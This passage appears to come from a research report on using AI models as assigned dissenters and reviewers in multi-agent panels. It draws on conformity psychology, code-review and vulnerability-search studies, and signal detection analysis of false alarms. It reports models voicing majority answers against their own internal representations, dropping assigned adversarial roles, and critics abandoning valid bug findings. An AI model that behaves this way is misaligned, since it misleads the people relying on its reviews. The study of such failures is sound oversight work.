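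Students made only a quarter as many errors when they had one ally who gave the correct answers. Even a coached dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced the students' error rate, to 9%. But when the ally joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the level that a unanimous majority produced. They rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

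Asch's students could see the right answer, and an ally made it easier to say so. A red-team seat might also make it easier for a model that would otherwise conform to give its own answer. But if every model on the panel makes the same mistake, none of them has the right answer to give, so the model in the red-team seat has to find the error first.

Management researchers have tested two ways of building conflict into group decisions: devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to attack the group's plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates its plan and a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found groups performed better with either technique than with expert advice that involved no conflict. In an experiment with middle managers, groups that used either technique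 also made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. Compared with members of the consensus groups, their members re-examined their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether acted dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments supposedly from three other people. Two agreed with the participant on a low sum. In the versions with dissent, the third argued for a high sum, always in the same words. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it. Acted dissent mostly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held.

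A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter produced better results than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the assigned view. These findings are compatible with the research on management groups, because acted dissent can be better than no dissent and still be worse than sincere dissent.

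### Does sincerity matter for a model?

Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people rethink a question because someone else really believes something different, not because of the information in the objection, and that they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. Another possible reason is that people assigned to disagree argue less well. Reviewing earlier work in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) note that people often argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it.

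The social consequences of dissent shouldn't deter a model, and the other problems may be avoidable. Asch's coached dissenters were also acting, but the students didn't know that. The audience's beliefs about the dissenter may therefore matter more than the dissenter's own. The designer of a model panel can avoid telling the other members that one of them was assigned to disagree, but hiding the assignment doesn't by itself make an objection persuasive. Qian's secretly instructed opponents rarely changed their partners' answers, although the questions were matters of opinion, so there was no error to expose.

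It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for a model, but one workable definition is that a model dissents sincerely if it would give the same answer without being assigned the role. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found a related gap between models' answers and their internal representations. They used questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, a model has to identify the country where a certain building stands before it can name that country's capital. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, which would follow from a different intermediate fact.

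Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity as they answered. In all four models tested, agents that gave in to their peers still represented the original intermediate fact, even when the prompt no longer showed their earlier answer. So a model can state the majority's answer while still internally representing a premise that leads to a different one. But these agents had not been instructed to object, and a model might work out the premise from the question without being committed to the answer that follows from it. Nemeth's design would be easy to repeat with models by labelling identical objections as sincere or assigned, but neither Ni and Zou nor Qian did this.

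An assigned dissenter's sincerity probably matters less when the other members can check the objection. If the dissenter names a line of code and an input that makes it fail, the panel can run the code whether or not the dissenter meant the objection. Nemeth suggests something similar for groups without a real dissenter. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after the team has decided to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. The memo's value seems to come from the work that goes into it, and a model can do that work for little money.

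An artificial dissenter can be useful to people even when they know it is artificial. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students plan a redesign of a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their own, some followed written prompts about conflicting interests, and some received objections from an AI agent, knowing that a machine had made them up. Students in the last two groups reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who reflected unaided. The agent led students to produce and discard more ideas than the written prompts did. The experiment measured changes of mind and edits, but not whether the students had been wrong.

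### Models that drop the role

A model given an adversarial role may not play it. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had models draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played all the characters, who proposed clauses, debated them and voted. Half of the sessions included an adversarial character called the Hegemon. Across six model families, the Hegemon voted against 25.4% of the proposals, but the rate varied widely. In that role, the model from Z-AI voted against 93.9%, while Mistral and Elephant Alpha voted for every proposal.

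These two models' Hegemons wrote opening proposals that resembled those of the cooperative characters before any discussion took place. The debate therefore didn't cause the resemblance, and more time or protection from the other members' arguments would not have helped. A designer who reads only the list of characters would wrongly think that all six model families had an adversary on the panel.

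The adversaries that did vote against proposals had no visible effect on the result. Constitutions from sessions with and without a Hegemon covered the same mix of themes. Six characters voted and the majority decided, so one vote could not defeat a proposal. Speaking order mattered more, because the software loaded the characters alphabetically and the same one always went first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses that could be traced to a character, compared with about 15% for most of the others. The Hegemon only loosely matches a red-team role, because it had its own agenda and a constitution has no correct answer. But as the vote counts illustrate, an assigned opponent can easily fail to oppose anything or lack the power to change the result.

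Models can also abandon an assigned role because it conflicts with their assessment of the facts. Juergen Dietrich's *When Roles Fail* (2026) measured this in a system that rates political statements. One model plays a critical advocate, another a balanced one and a third a charitable one, and all three see a fact-check. In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 30 statements five times each and scored how well the facts supported them. Another model then judged from the text whether each review was actually critical.

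Gemini stayed critical in all 22 reviews that gave the facts the lowest score, in 78% of the 72 that found a statement selectively distorted, and in none of the 54 that scored the facts positively. For example, it was supposed to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with wide support among economists, but it defended the claim in two of the five reviews. In the charitable role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was always charitable to statements it considered plausible and never to those it considered distorted.

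This evidence has some weaknesses. The models produced the scores themselves, so a review that praises the facts and a review that isn't critical may be nearly the same thing. Gemini also wrote the fact-checks that it then read as critic. The charitable advocate's prompt included a rule that fact-checks take priority, so Claude may have been following instructions. The choice of model also mattered. With the same prompt and English statements, Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude.

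A critic that stops attacking when the facts support a claim can help a panel find errors, because its continued objections then carry some information, which they wouldn't if it attacked everything. But the critic relies on its own view of the facts. If it shares the panel's mistake, the wrong answer will look sound to it, and it will probably stop objecting where the panel needs it to continue.

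Other critics raise valid objections and then drop them. In *Adversarial Review*, by Qiu and Gill, a reviewer assesses a piece of code and a critic assesses the review. The two exchange up to five rounds of comments before the main agent changes anything. All of them are copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument about the file in general and cited no code. The critic gave in, like the ally who joined the majority in Asch's experiment, and the final review omitted the bug.

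Qiu and Gill tested the method on 100 real code changes, comparing its comments with those of the human reviewers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method finds more of what the humans found and adds fewer other comments. The reviewer and critic scored 0.457, less than a single reviewer (0.495) or two reviewers working independently (0.503).

They then changed only the prompts. The critic now had to choose between agreeing, disagreeing with a citation of the code, and raising a concern that it couldn't back with code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted it, so a confident general reply was no longer enough. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. However, Qiu and Gill tested the remedy on the same set of changes in which they had found the failures, and the lead over two independent reviewers is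 small. The measure also penalises correct comments that no human made.

The critic helped on other tasks even without the new rules. On 105 programming problems, the main agent's code passed 87% of the time with the reviewer and critic and 77% with a single reviewer, a difference of about ten problems. On 500 real bug reports, the pair raised the success rate from 71.6% to 75.2% and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One of the bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib, and the agent working alone treated its symptom. The reviewer made the same mistake, but the critic, a copy of the same model, noticed it at once, and the resulting patch was the only one that passed the hidden tests.

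### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal gives the fullest account of red-team seats in real work, based on a 31-day search for flaws in security libraries, compilers and the official C++ language standard. Language models report many plausible flaws that don't exist, so most of Agarwal's procedure serves to reject those reports.

In its final form, the procedure starts with several agents that search different parts of a program. Each suspected flaw then goes through four stages:

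- In Stage A, one agent argues that the flaw is real, and two that haven't seen its argument try to refute the claim. The claim survives if neither of them finds a refutation based on the code and the advocate makes a plausible case.
- Stage B has two advocates and three refuters. One refuter sees all the earlier analysis, one sees only the claim, and the last, a stronger model, sees a selective summary.
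- In Stage C, agents test the claim by running the software where possible.
- In Stage D, a model from a different family receives a short summary and makes its own critique.

A human chooses the targets, reviews what is left and can overrule the agents. Agarwal estimates that the agents rejected about 135 of 171 suspected security flaws, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of the claims and Stage B about 42% of the rest. The search led to four officially registered vulnerabilities and a correction to the C++ standard, and cost about $250 in subscription fees. Agarwal decided afterwards which stage many of the rejections belonged to, and the figures aren't quite consistent. The first two stages would leave about 37 claims and the whole procedure left 36, a difference of about one, but Agarwal credits the critic from a different model family alone with about five rejections.

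Ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw before this procedure was complete. More than 80 agents worked on that search, including some instructed to refute claims, and a stronger model acting as arbiter also endorsed the flaw. The instruction to refute didn't prevent the error because the refuters made the same false assumption as everyone else. Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from work on the C++ standard, where agents can only reason about the text. A single test had exposed the error, so Agarwal then made testing compulsory for security claims.

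A unanimous rejection can be wrong too. Agents found a real flaw in lcms2, a library that handles colour in images, but reviewers unanimously advised against reporting it because they thought no attacker could plausibly trigger it. Agarwal overruled them and had another agent look for a practical trigger. It found one, and the flaw became one of the four registered vulnerabilities. The procedure had pushed only towards rejection, and it took a human decision to revive the claim. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to revive unanimously rejected claims, but hasn't tested one.

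Other incidents bear on what the holder sees and which model holds the role. When three agents misread the byte order in a specification, a stronger model that started without their analysis caught the mistake. Its greater strength, not having read their reasoning, or both might explain why. The outside model that found errors in 3 of 19 approved fixes was OpenAI's Codex. The fixes were for libfuse, a library for building file systems, and Codex also found three bugs there that Claude agents had missed. More Claude agents had looked at the same code without finding these errors, so another look alone doesn't explain the result. But Codex may have been better at the task, and three errors is a small sample.

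Too little information can also mislead a reviewer. Several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in the list of changes to an earlier proposal. The refuters did catch this false claim and three others about the standard.

Agarwal acknowledges the study's limits. One experienced person ran the whole search, and nobody has repeated it independently. The procedure changed along the way, with 56 rules written down after particular failures. The study had no ablation, a comparison that removes one part of the procedure and keeps the rest the same. The early search with more than 80 agents produced no registered flaws and a later one with about 15 agents produced two, but the two searches examined different software. The campaign shows that red-team seats can be part of a productive process, but not how much they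 contributed. Agarwal also did not measure how many other real flaws the agents rejected.

### A safety lead with authority

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the controlled comparisons that Agarwal's search lacks, although its teams have no adversarial roles. It examines why teams of agents make less safe choices than a single agent using the same model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

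Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it will miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 27 of the 28 costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches, so it mainly reflects whether the agents put catching sepsis or staying within the budget first.

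The standard team had eight coders and a manager who divided the work into eight parts. Srinivasan and colleagues tested several variations of this team, running each about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In the review versions, a coder could not finish a part until a reviewer approved it. Depending on the version, the reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager. In the safety-review versions, reviewers also had to consider the behaviour of the whole system and request changes if they saw a safety problem. Neither kind of review reliably made teams as safe as a single agent.

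In another version, one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In a further version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the percentage-point change in the safety score compared with the standard team.

| Model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with specification | Team with both |
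|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

The combination was the most reliable. The lead alone worked well with three models, less well with Opus 4.7 and not at all with Opus 4.1. Giving the job to one agent also mattered. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system, with permission to fix any part, did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager.

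A model's review of the logs points to a likely reason. In standard teams, agents less often ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams and 76% of the lead's benefit, but only 6% of the specification's benefit, which seems to have come from making the agents more cautious in general. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so these percentages don't prove that more testing caused the higher scores.

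On a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off page views against misinformation. The lead alone raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The specification alone raised it by 5.3 points, and the two together raised it by 8.5. A single agent scored 12.4 points above the standard team. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's, and adding a specification made them more ethical still.

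These results concern a safety trade-off, not factual errors. A sepsis program could get a perfect safety score by treating everyone, even if it were no better at recognising sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the team with both changes scored about 25 points higher than a single agent, but it may have been more cautious rather than more accurate. The results also come only from Claude models. The most relevant finding for review is that a safety lead made it more likely that someone would test the complete program and notice what was wrong.

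### How to fill the seat

The best experimental evidence concerns what the model assigned to disagree can do about a problem. Having one vote out of six had no visible effect on the draft constitutions, even when the Hegemon used that vote. The reviewers in the sepsis task had more power, since they could hold up a coder's part of the program, but they did not reliably make the whole program safer. A single agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change it usually made it safer, especially when it had a written standard to work from. It is reasonable to expect the same arrangement to help a panel act on factual errors, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. They also gave that agent both responsibility and authority, so an adviser with a clear responsibility but no authority might have done as well. A dissenting model with a veto will also block some sound work.

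The dissenting model should be told to give evidence. Qiu and Gill's critic did better when unsupported replies could no longer settle a dispute, and the refuters in the OpenSSL search failed while they were not required to run a test. Telling a model only to disagree is less effective, because some models ignore the order and others follow it only when they already doubt the answer. If the main worry is that members keep quiet, assigning one dissenter may also be the wrong approach. It does little to bring a whole panel below the withholding threshold that Mansuri and colleagues describe, and their instruction to every member to be honest is better suited to doing so.

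The evidence for choosing a dissenter from another model family is suggestive. Codex's three corrections are consistent with the gain from an outside reviewer in Song's experiment, but in both cases the outside model may simply have been the better reviewer. There is much stronger evidence that models differ in how well they dissent. A team should therefore test a candidate in the role, using flawed items that the rest of the panel approved, before relying on it to dissent.

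The evidence on what the assigned dissenter should see is limited to individual cases and an argument from research on conformity. Models often move towards answers they have seen, so the dissenter should probably judge the item before reading the panel's reasoning. But a dissenter that sees too little may miss the one document that explains an apparent error. Agarwal's Stage B uses two kinds of refuter, one given the full analysis and one given only the claim. It gives more weight to a fresh agent that reaches a different conclusion than to agreement among agents that have read the same analysis.

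## False alarms from reviewers told to find fault

A red-team seat can raise a panel's detection rate without making the panel better at judging. A model told to look for reasons an answer is wrong may notice flaws it would otherwise have missed. It may also object more often to sound and flawed work alike. Either change increases the number of flaws caught, so the detection rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

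### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes between getting better at spotting flaws and becoming more willing to report them. The theory assumes that a reviewer finds each item suspicious to some degree and flags it if the suspicion passes a cut-off. Flawed items look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off. A reviewer that only lowers its cut-off catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, but is no better at telling good work from bad.

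If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the two familiar rates determine both numbers:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when it flags readily.

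In an invented example, two reviewers each check the same 1,000 changes to a program, 100 of which are flawed.

| | Plain reviewer | Fault-finding reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes caught, of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 900 | 45 | 270 |
| Flags that are right | 57% | 24% |
| Approvals that are right | 96% | 98% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | −0.3 |

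The fault-finding reviewer catches 25 more flaws, but it is worse at telling flawed changes from sound ones. If the plain reviewer lowered its cut-off until it also caught 85 flaws, it would raise about 175 false alarms instead of 270. With their current cut-offs, the fault-finding reviewer may still be the better choice. It raises nine more false alarms for each extra flaw it catches, which is worthwhile if missing a flaw is more than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. Overall accuracy doesn't show this tradeoff. The plain reviewer is right about 91.5% of the changes and the fault-finding one about 71.5%, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 90% while catching no flaws.

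Reviewers can become more suspicious without being told to find fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without such an account. As the accounts became more detailed, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model, while two Claude models barely changed. Since the models already caught nearly every bad recommendation, extra suspicion could add little except false alarms.

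A falling false alarm rate can be just as misleading, because the reviewer may have become more lenient without getting better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open-weight models check solutions to mathematics problems. When a model first saw a record of itself checking and repairing another solution, its false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The researchers found that the models had become more lenient but did not detect any improvement in their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, although the test for improvement was weaker than the test for leniency.

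### Correct hardware designs rejected

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The modules in each pair share a specification, but simulations confirmed that one is correct and the other has a bug. Each of the twelve reviewers saw one module at a time and could not run it. Claude Haiku 5.5 counts as two reviewers because it was tested with and without extended thinking.

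Eleven of the twelve reviewers each missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. In total, the twelve rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Their prompt warned them not to assume that code with valid syntax works correctly, but it did not tell them to find fault. They misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or coding style, and objected to legal syntax. There was only one module that all twelve got wrong, and the cause was a mismatch between its specification and the reference design.

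A reviewer that rejects most modules will catch most bugs, but sometimes for the wrong reason, so Mahmud had other models check the explanations and a human review the doubtful ones. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of the catches. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining only 41%.

The low rate of missed bugs may not carry over to larger programs. These modules were at most 134 lines long, and most came from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data. By comparison, Opus missed nearly half of the flawed Django patches.

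On Mahmud's standard form, reviewers gave their verdict before their reason. In another test, reviewers had to trace the design step by step and write their reasons before the verdict. The table shows the four reviewers whose false alarms fell most clearly, with sensitivity calculated from the two error rates.

| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Bugs missed | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
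| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 1.89 → 2.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% → 18.4% | 2.6% → 14.0% | 1.85 → 1.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% → 15.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 2.10 → 2.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% → 28.9% | 26.3% → 36.0% | 0.86 → 0.91 |

Gemma became better at telling good designs from bad. GPT-4.1 mini mostly became more lenient, rejecting 40 fewer correct modules but missing 13 more bugs. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 84% because half the modules in the test were correct. A team that fears missed bugs more than false alarms might still prefer the original form. These sensitivities are rough, since some are based on only two or three missed bugs. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

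The order of the reason and the verdict mattered more than the instruction to trace the design. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict didn't help, but combining the two changes added about 13 points. Once a model had written its verdict, further reasoning rarely changed it. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite one.

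Mahmud also had each of three models judge every module five times and took the majority verdict. That didn't help either, because all five verdicts matched on 93% to 94% of the modules. A panel of copies of one model would therefore agree unanimously on most of its false alarms.

### Invented objections

Asking for reasons can also make false alarms more common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation after the answer, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

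On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 74.1% with the second and 87.9% with the third. From the first prompt to the third, it went from rejecting 184 correct programs to rejecting 451, and from missing 19 bugs to missing almost none, so it rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught. Other models reacted differently. Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs on all three sets of tasks when asked for an explanation, but more than it had at first when also asked for a fix.

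These results are compatible with Mahmud's, because Jin and Chen's models explained themselves only after giving a verdict, so the explanation couldn't inform it. That order doesn't explain why false alarms increased. They probably increased because a request to explain and repair faults suggests that there are faults to find.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 rejections of correct programs. Four types accounted for 87% of them.

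| Type of objection | Share | What the model claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of an input that fails |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the task never stated |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code mishandles a limit, such as using "less than" for "at most" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the model has misunderstood |

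Most objections were claims about what the code does, and few were about style, speed or rounding, so Jin and Chen tested them by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average share of correct MBPP programs rejected fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, with a small increase in missed bugs for most models.

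But the filter relied partly on the benchmark's own tests. A team that had such tests would normally run them before asking for a review. The experiment is good evidence that running the code disproves many objections, but it probably overstates how well the filter would work with weaker tests.

### Sceptics that refute real errors

In a search like Agarwal's, reviewers assess claims that something is wrong, so a sceptic that objects too readily will reject reports of real errors. For example, reviewers unanimously advised against reporting the lcms2 flaw, which was real.

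Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sceptic's instructions matter in *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which are products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Claude Opus 5 searched 565 notes from three products and flagged 5,898 possible errors that it considered important enough to review. Two sceptics, another instance of Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked each possible error against the note and the transcript. They were told to refute it if a refutation was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements.

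Opus refuted 90.6% of the candidates and GPT-5.5 refuted 81.3%. They agreed on 86.2%, but two sceptics with these refutation rates would agree on about 75% by chance. 618 candidates survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error.

Fox and colleagues gave Opus 1,295 of the candidates with a more lenient instruction, to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, with 902 verdicts changing, all from refuted to kept. This looks like a shift in criterion, but the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity because they had no answer key. Adding the second sceptic and the tiebreaker to Opus's strict review raised the share kept by only one percentage point, so the wording of the instruction mattered far more here than adding a second model family.

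The researchers also audited some of the refusals. GPT-5.5 reread 40 rejected claims that a note had left something out, and classified the reasons for rejecting them:

- 17 omissions were not important enough to count.
- 9 concerned facts that this kind of note didn't need.
- 10 concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note.
- 3 were real omissions that the panel had wrongly dismissed.
- 1 concerned a fact that nobody had mentioned in the consultation.

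By this count, only one of the 40 claims was simply false, and most of the others failed because the fact was not important enough or belonged elsewhere. But GPT-5.5 had served on the panel it was auditing. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten of the refusals, including the three that GPT-5.5 had called mistakes. The physician could judge eight of the ten and found none of those eight wrongly refused.

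In a separate blind test, that physician and an independent clinician reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but refuted, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Both checks can be right, because a genuine error can still be open to a defensible refutation. The clinicians may also have been too ready to agree, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, counting those the panel had confirmed.

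Under the strict instruction, the panel was more likely to confirm errors that a sceptic could check by reading the text. It confirmed 32.2% of the candidate errors about a wrong dose or measurement but only 6.1% of those about a missing fact. A panel told to refute whatever it can will therefore reject many objections that call for judgment, even if they matter to the person using the work.

### Judges that approve nearly everything

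Judges can also err in the opposite direction, by accepting invalid work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, and then judged whether the feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

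Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. They replaced it with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of 14 votes are objections. The veto caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones.

Even if any single judge could have vetoed feedback, more than a quarter of the invalid feedback would have got through, because all 14 judges accepted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected feedback much more readily than the other judges. By itself it caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than the veto actually used, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

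A model that judges leniently on one task may judge harshly on another, because its leaning depends on the task and the prompt as well as on the model. GPT-4.1 accepted at least 83.8% of the valid feedback in this study, but in Mahmud's it accepted only 41% of the correct hardware designs when it had to give its verdict first.

Jain and colleagues chose four objections because that number gave the best estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. They needed the human labels to find that number. A different number may be best for deciding whether to accept a particular item.

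### How many objections should block an item

The right number depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of items that are flawed. Blocking the items that receive exactly k objections avoids some misses and creates some false alarms. It is worthwhile when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − p) / p] × [s(k) / f(k)],

where s(k) is the share of sound items that receive k objections and f(k) is the share of flawed items that do. If more objections make a flaw more likely, as they normally should, the best threshold is the smallest k that meets this condition.

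Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 60% of flaws and flags 5% of sound changes, like the plain reviewer in the earlier example. The table shows the results they would get on 1,000 changes if one in ten is flawed and if one in a hundred is flawed.

| Objections needed to block | Flaws caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Flaws caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
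| 1 | 94 | 128 | 9.4 | 141 |
| 2 | 65 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

When one change in ten is flawed, lowering the threshold for blocking a change from two objections to one catches 29 more flaws and adds 122 false alarms, or about four per extra flaw caught. A single objection should then be enough to block a change if a miss is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. When only one change in a hundred is flawed, the same step adds about 47 false alarms for each extra flaw caught. So even with equally good reviewers, letting one objection block a change could suit an experimental program full of bugs but be a nuisance in a mature one.

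Mahmud's results allow the same calculation for a real pair of reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If rejecting a module required both to object, they would miss 4 of the 114 bugs and reject 1 of the 114 correct modules. If either objection were enough, they would miss 1 bug and reject 7 correct modules. Rejecting on either objection therefore adds two false alarms for each extra bug caught when half the modules are buggy, and 18 when one in ten is. The counts are small, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

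The three-reviewer example is too optimistic if reviewers share errors. A flaw that every reviewer misses goes undetected at any threshold, and if reviewers invent the same requirement, two or three objections to a sound change may provide little more evidence than one. A team should therefore measure f(k) and s(k) by counting its own panel's objections to items with known answers, instead of multiplying the rates of individual reviewers.

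When any one reviewer can block a change, larger panels also block more sound changes. If ten independent reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, together they will block about 40% of them. Giving a veto to the fault-finding reviewer from the first example would block at least 30% of sound changes, even if the other members raised no false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after an objection. If an objection stops a release until an engineer has investigated, false alarms delay releases and waste engineers' time, and engineers who see too many may start to ignore them. If the panel can run a quick test of the claim instead, one objection can be enough to trigger the test, even if it would not be enough to block the change.

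## Listing the options that were ruled out

When a panel settles on an answer, it rejects others, one of which may be right. A reviewer who sees only the chosen answer can look for faults in it but can't check why the panel rejected the alternatives. An exclusion list is supposed to make that check possible.

### A record and a ban

"Excluded options" can mean either a record of the options a panel considered and rejected, with the reason for each rejection, or a list of options that reviewers are banned from considering. Even if both contain the same options, reviewers can use the record to catch a mistaken rejection, whereas the ban prevents them from reconsidering it.

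Suppose a web service ran slowly from 14:00 to 15:00 local time because its database was overloaded, and a panel has to find the cause. The panel checks the database's load on a dashboard that displays times in UTC, two hours behind local time. It mistakes these for local times, so it looks at a period after the slowdown and sees a low load. It concludes that the service ran short of memory, and writes down the causes it rejected.

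| Rejected cause | Reason | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded database | Load stayed below 20% from 14:00 to 15:00 | Database load graph |
| Faulty new release | The last release was three days earlier | Release log |
| Network fault | Other services on the same network ran normally | Network status page |

A reviewer with this record can open the load graph, notice the time zone and find the overload. If the reviewer is told only to leave out the database, the release and the network, they will search the remaining causes, probably decide that memory is the best explanation, and agree with the panel. That agreement is very weak evidence that the panel is right, because the instruction had already excluded the correct answer.

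A record can accidentally become a ban. If someone shortens the first entry to "database: ruled out", the next model has nothing to check and will probably treat the exclusion as settled.

Banning an option is sometimes appropriate. If a company has decided not to change its database supplier, a panel choosing a repair shouldn't spend time on that option. But that ban follows from a decision, whereas "the database was not overloaded" is a factual claim that can be disproved with a graph. A list of past rejections, like the one in Agarwal's procedure, also saves repeated work, and new agents can dispute the reasons it records.

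### Why a record might help people

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge an incomplete list of possible causes. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that fails to start. They estimated how often each branch would be to blame. Those who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. This group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

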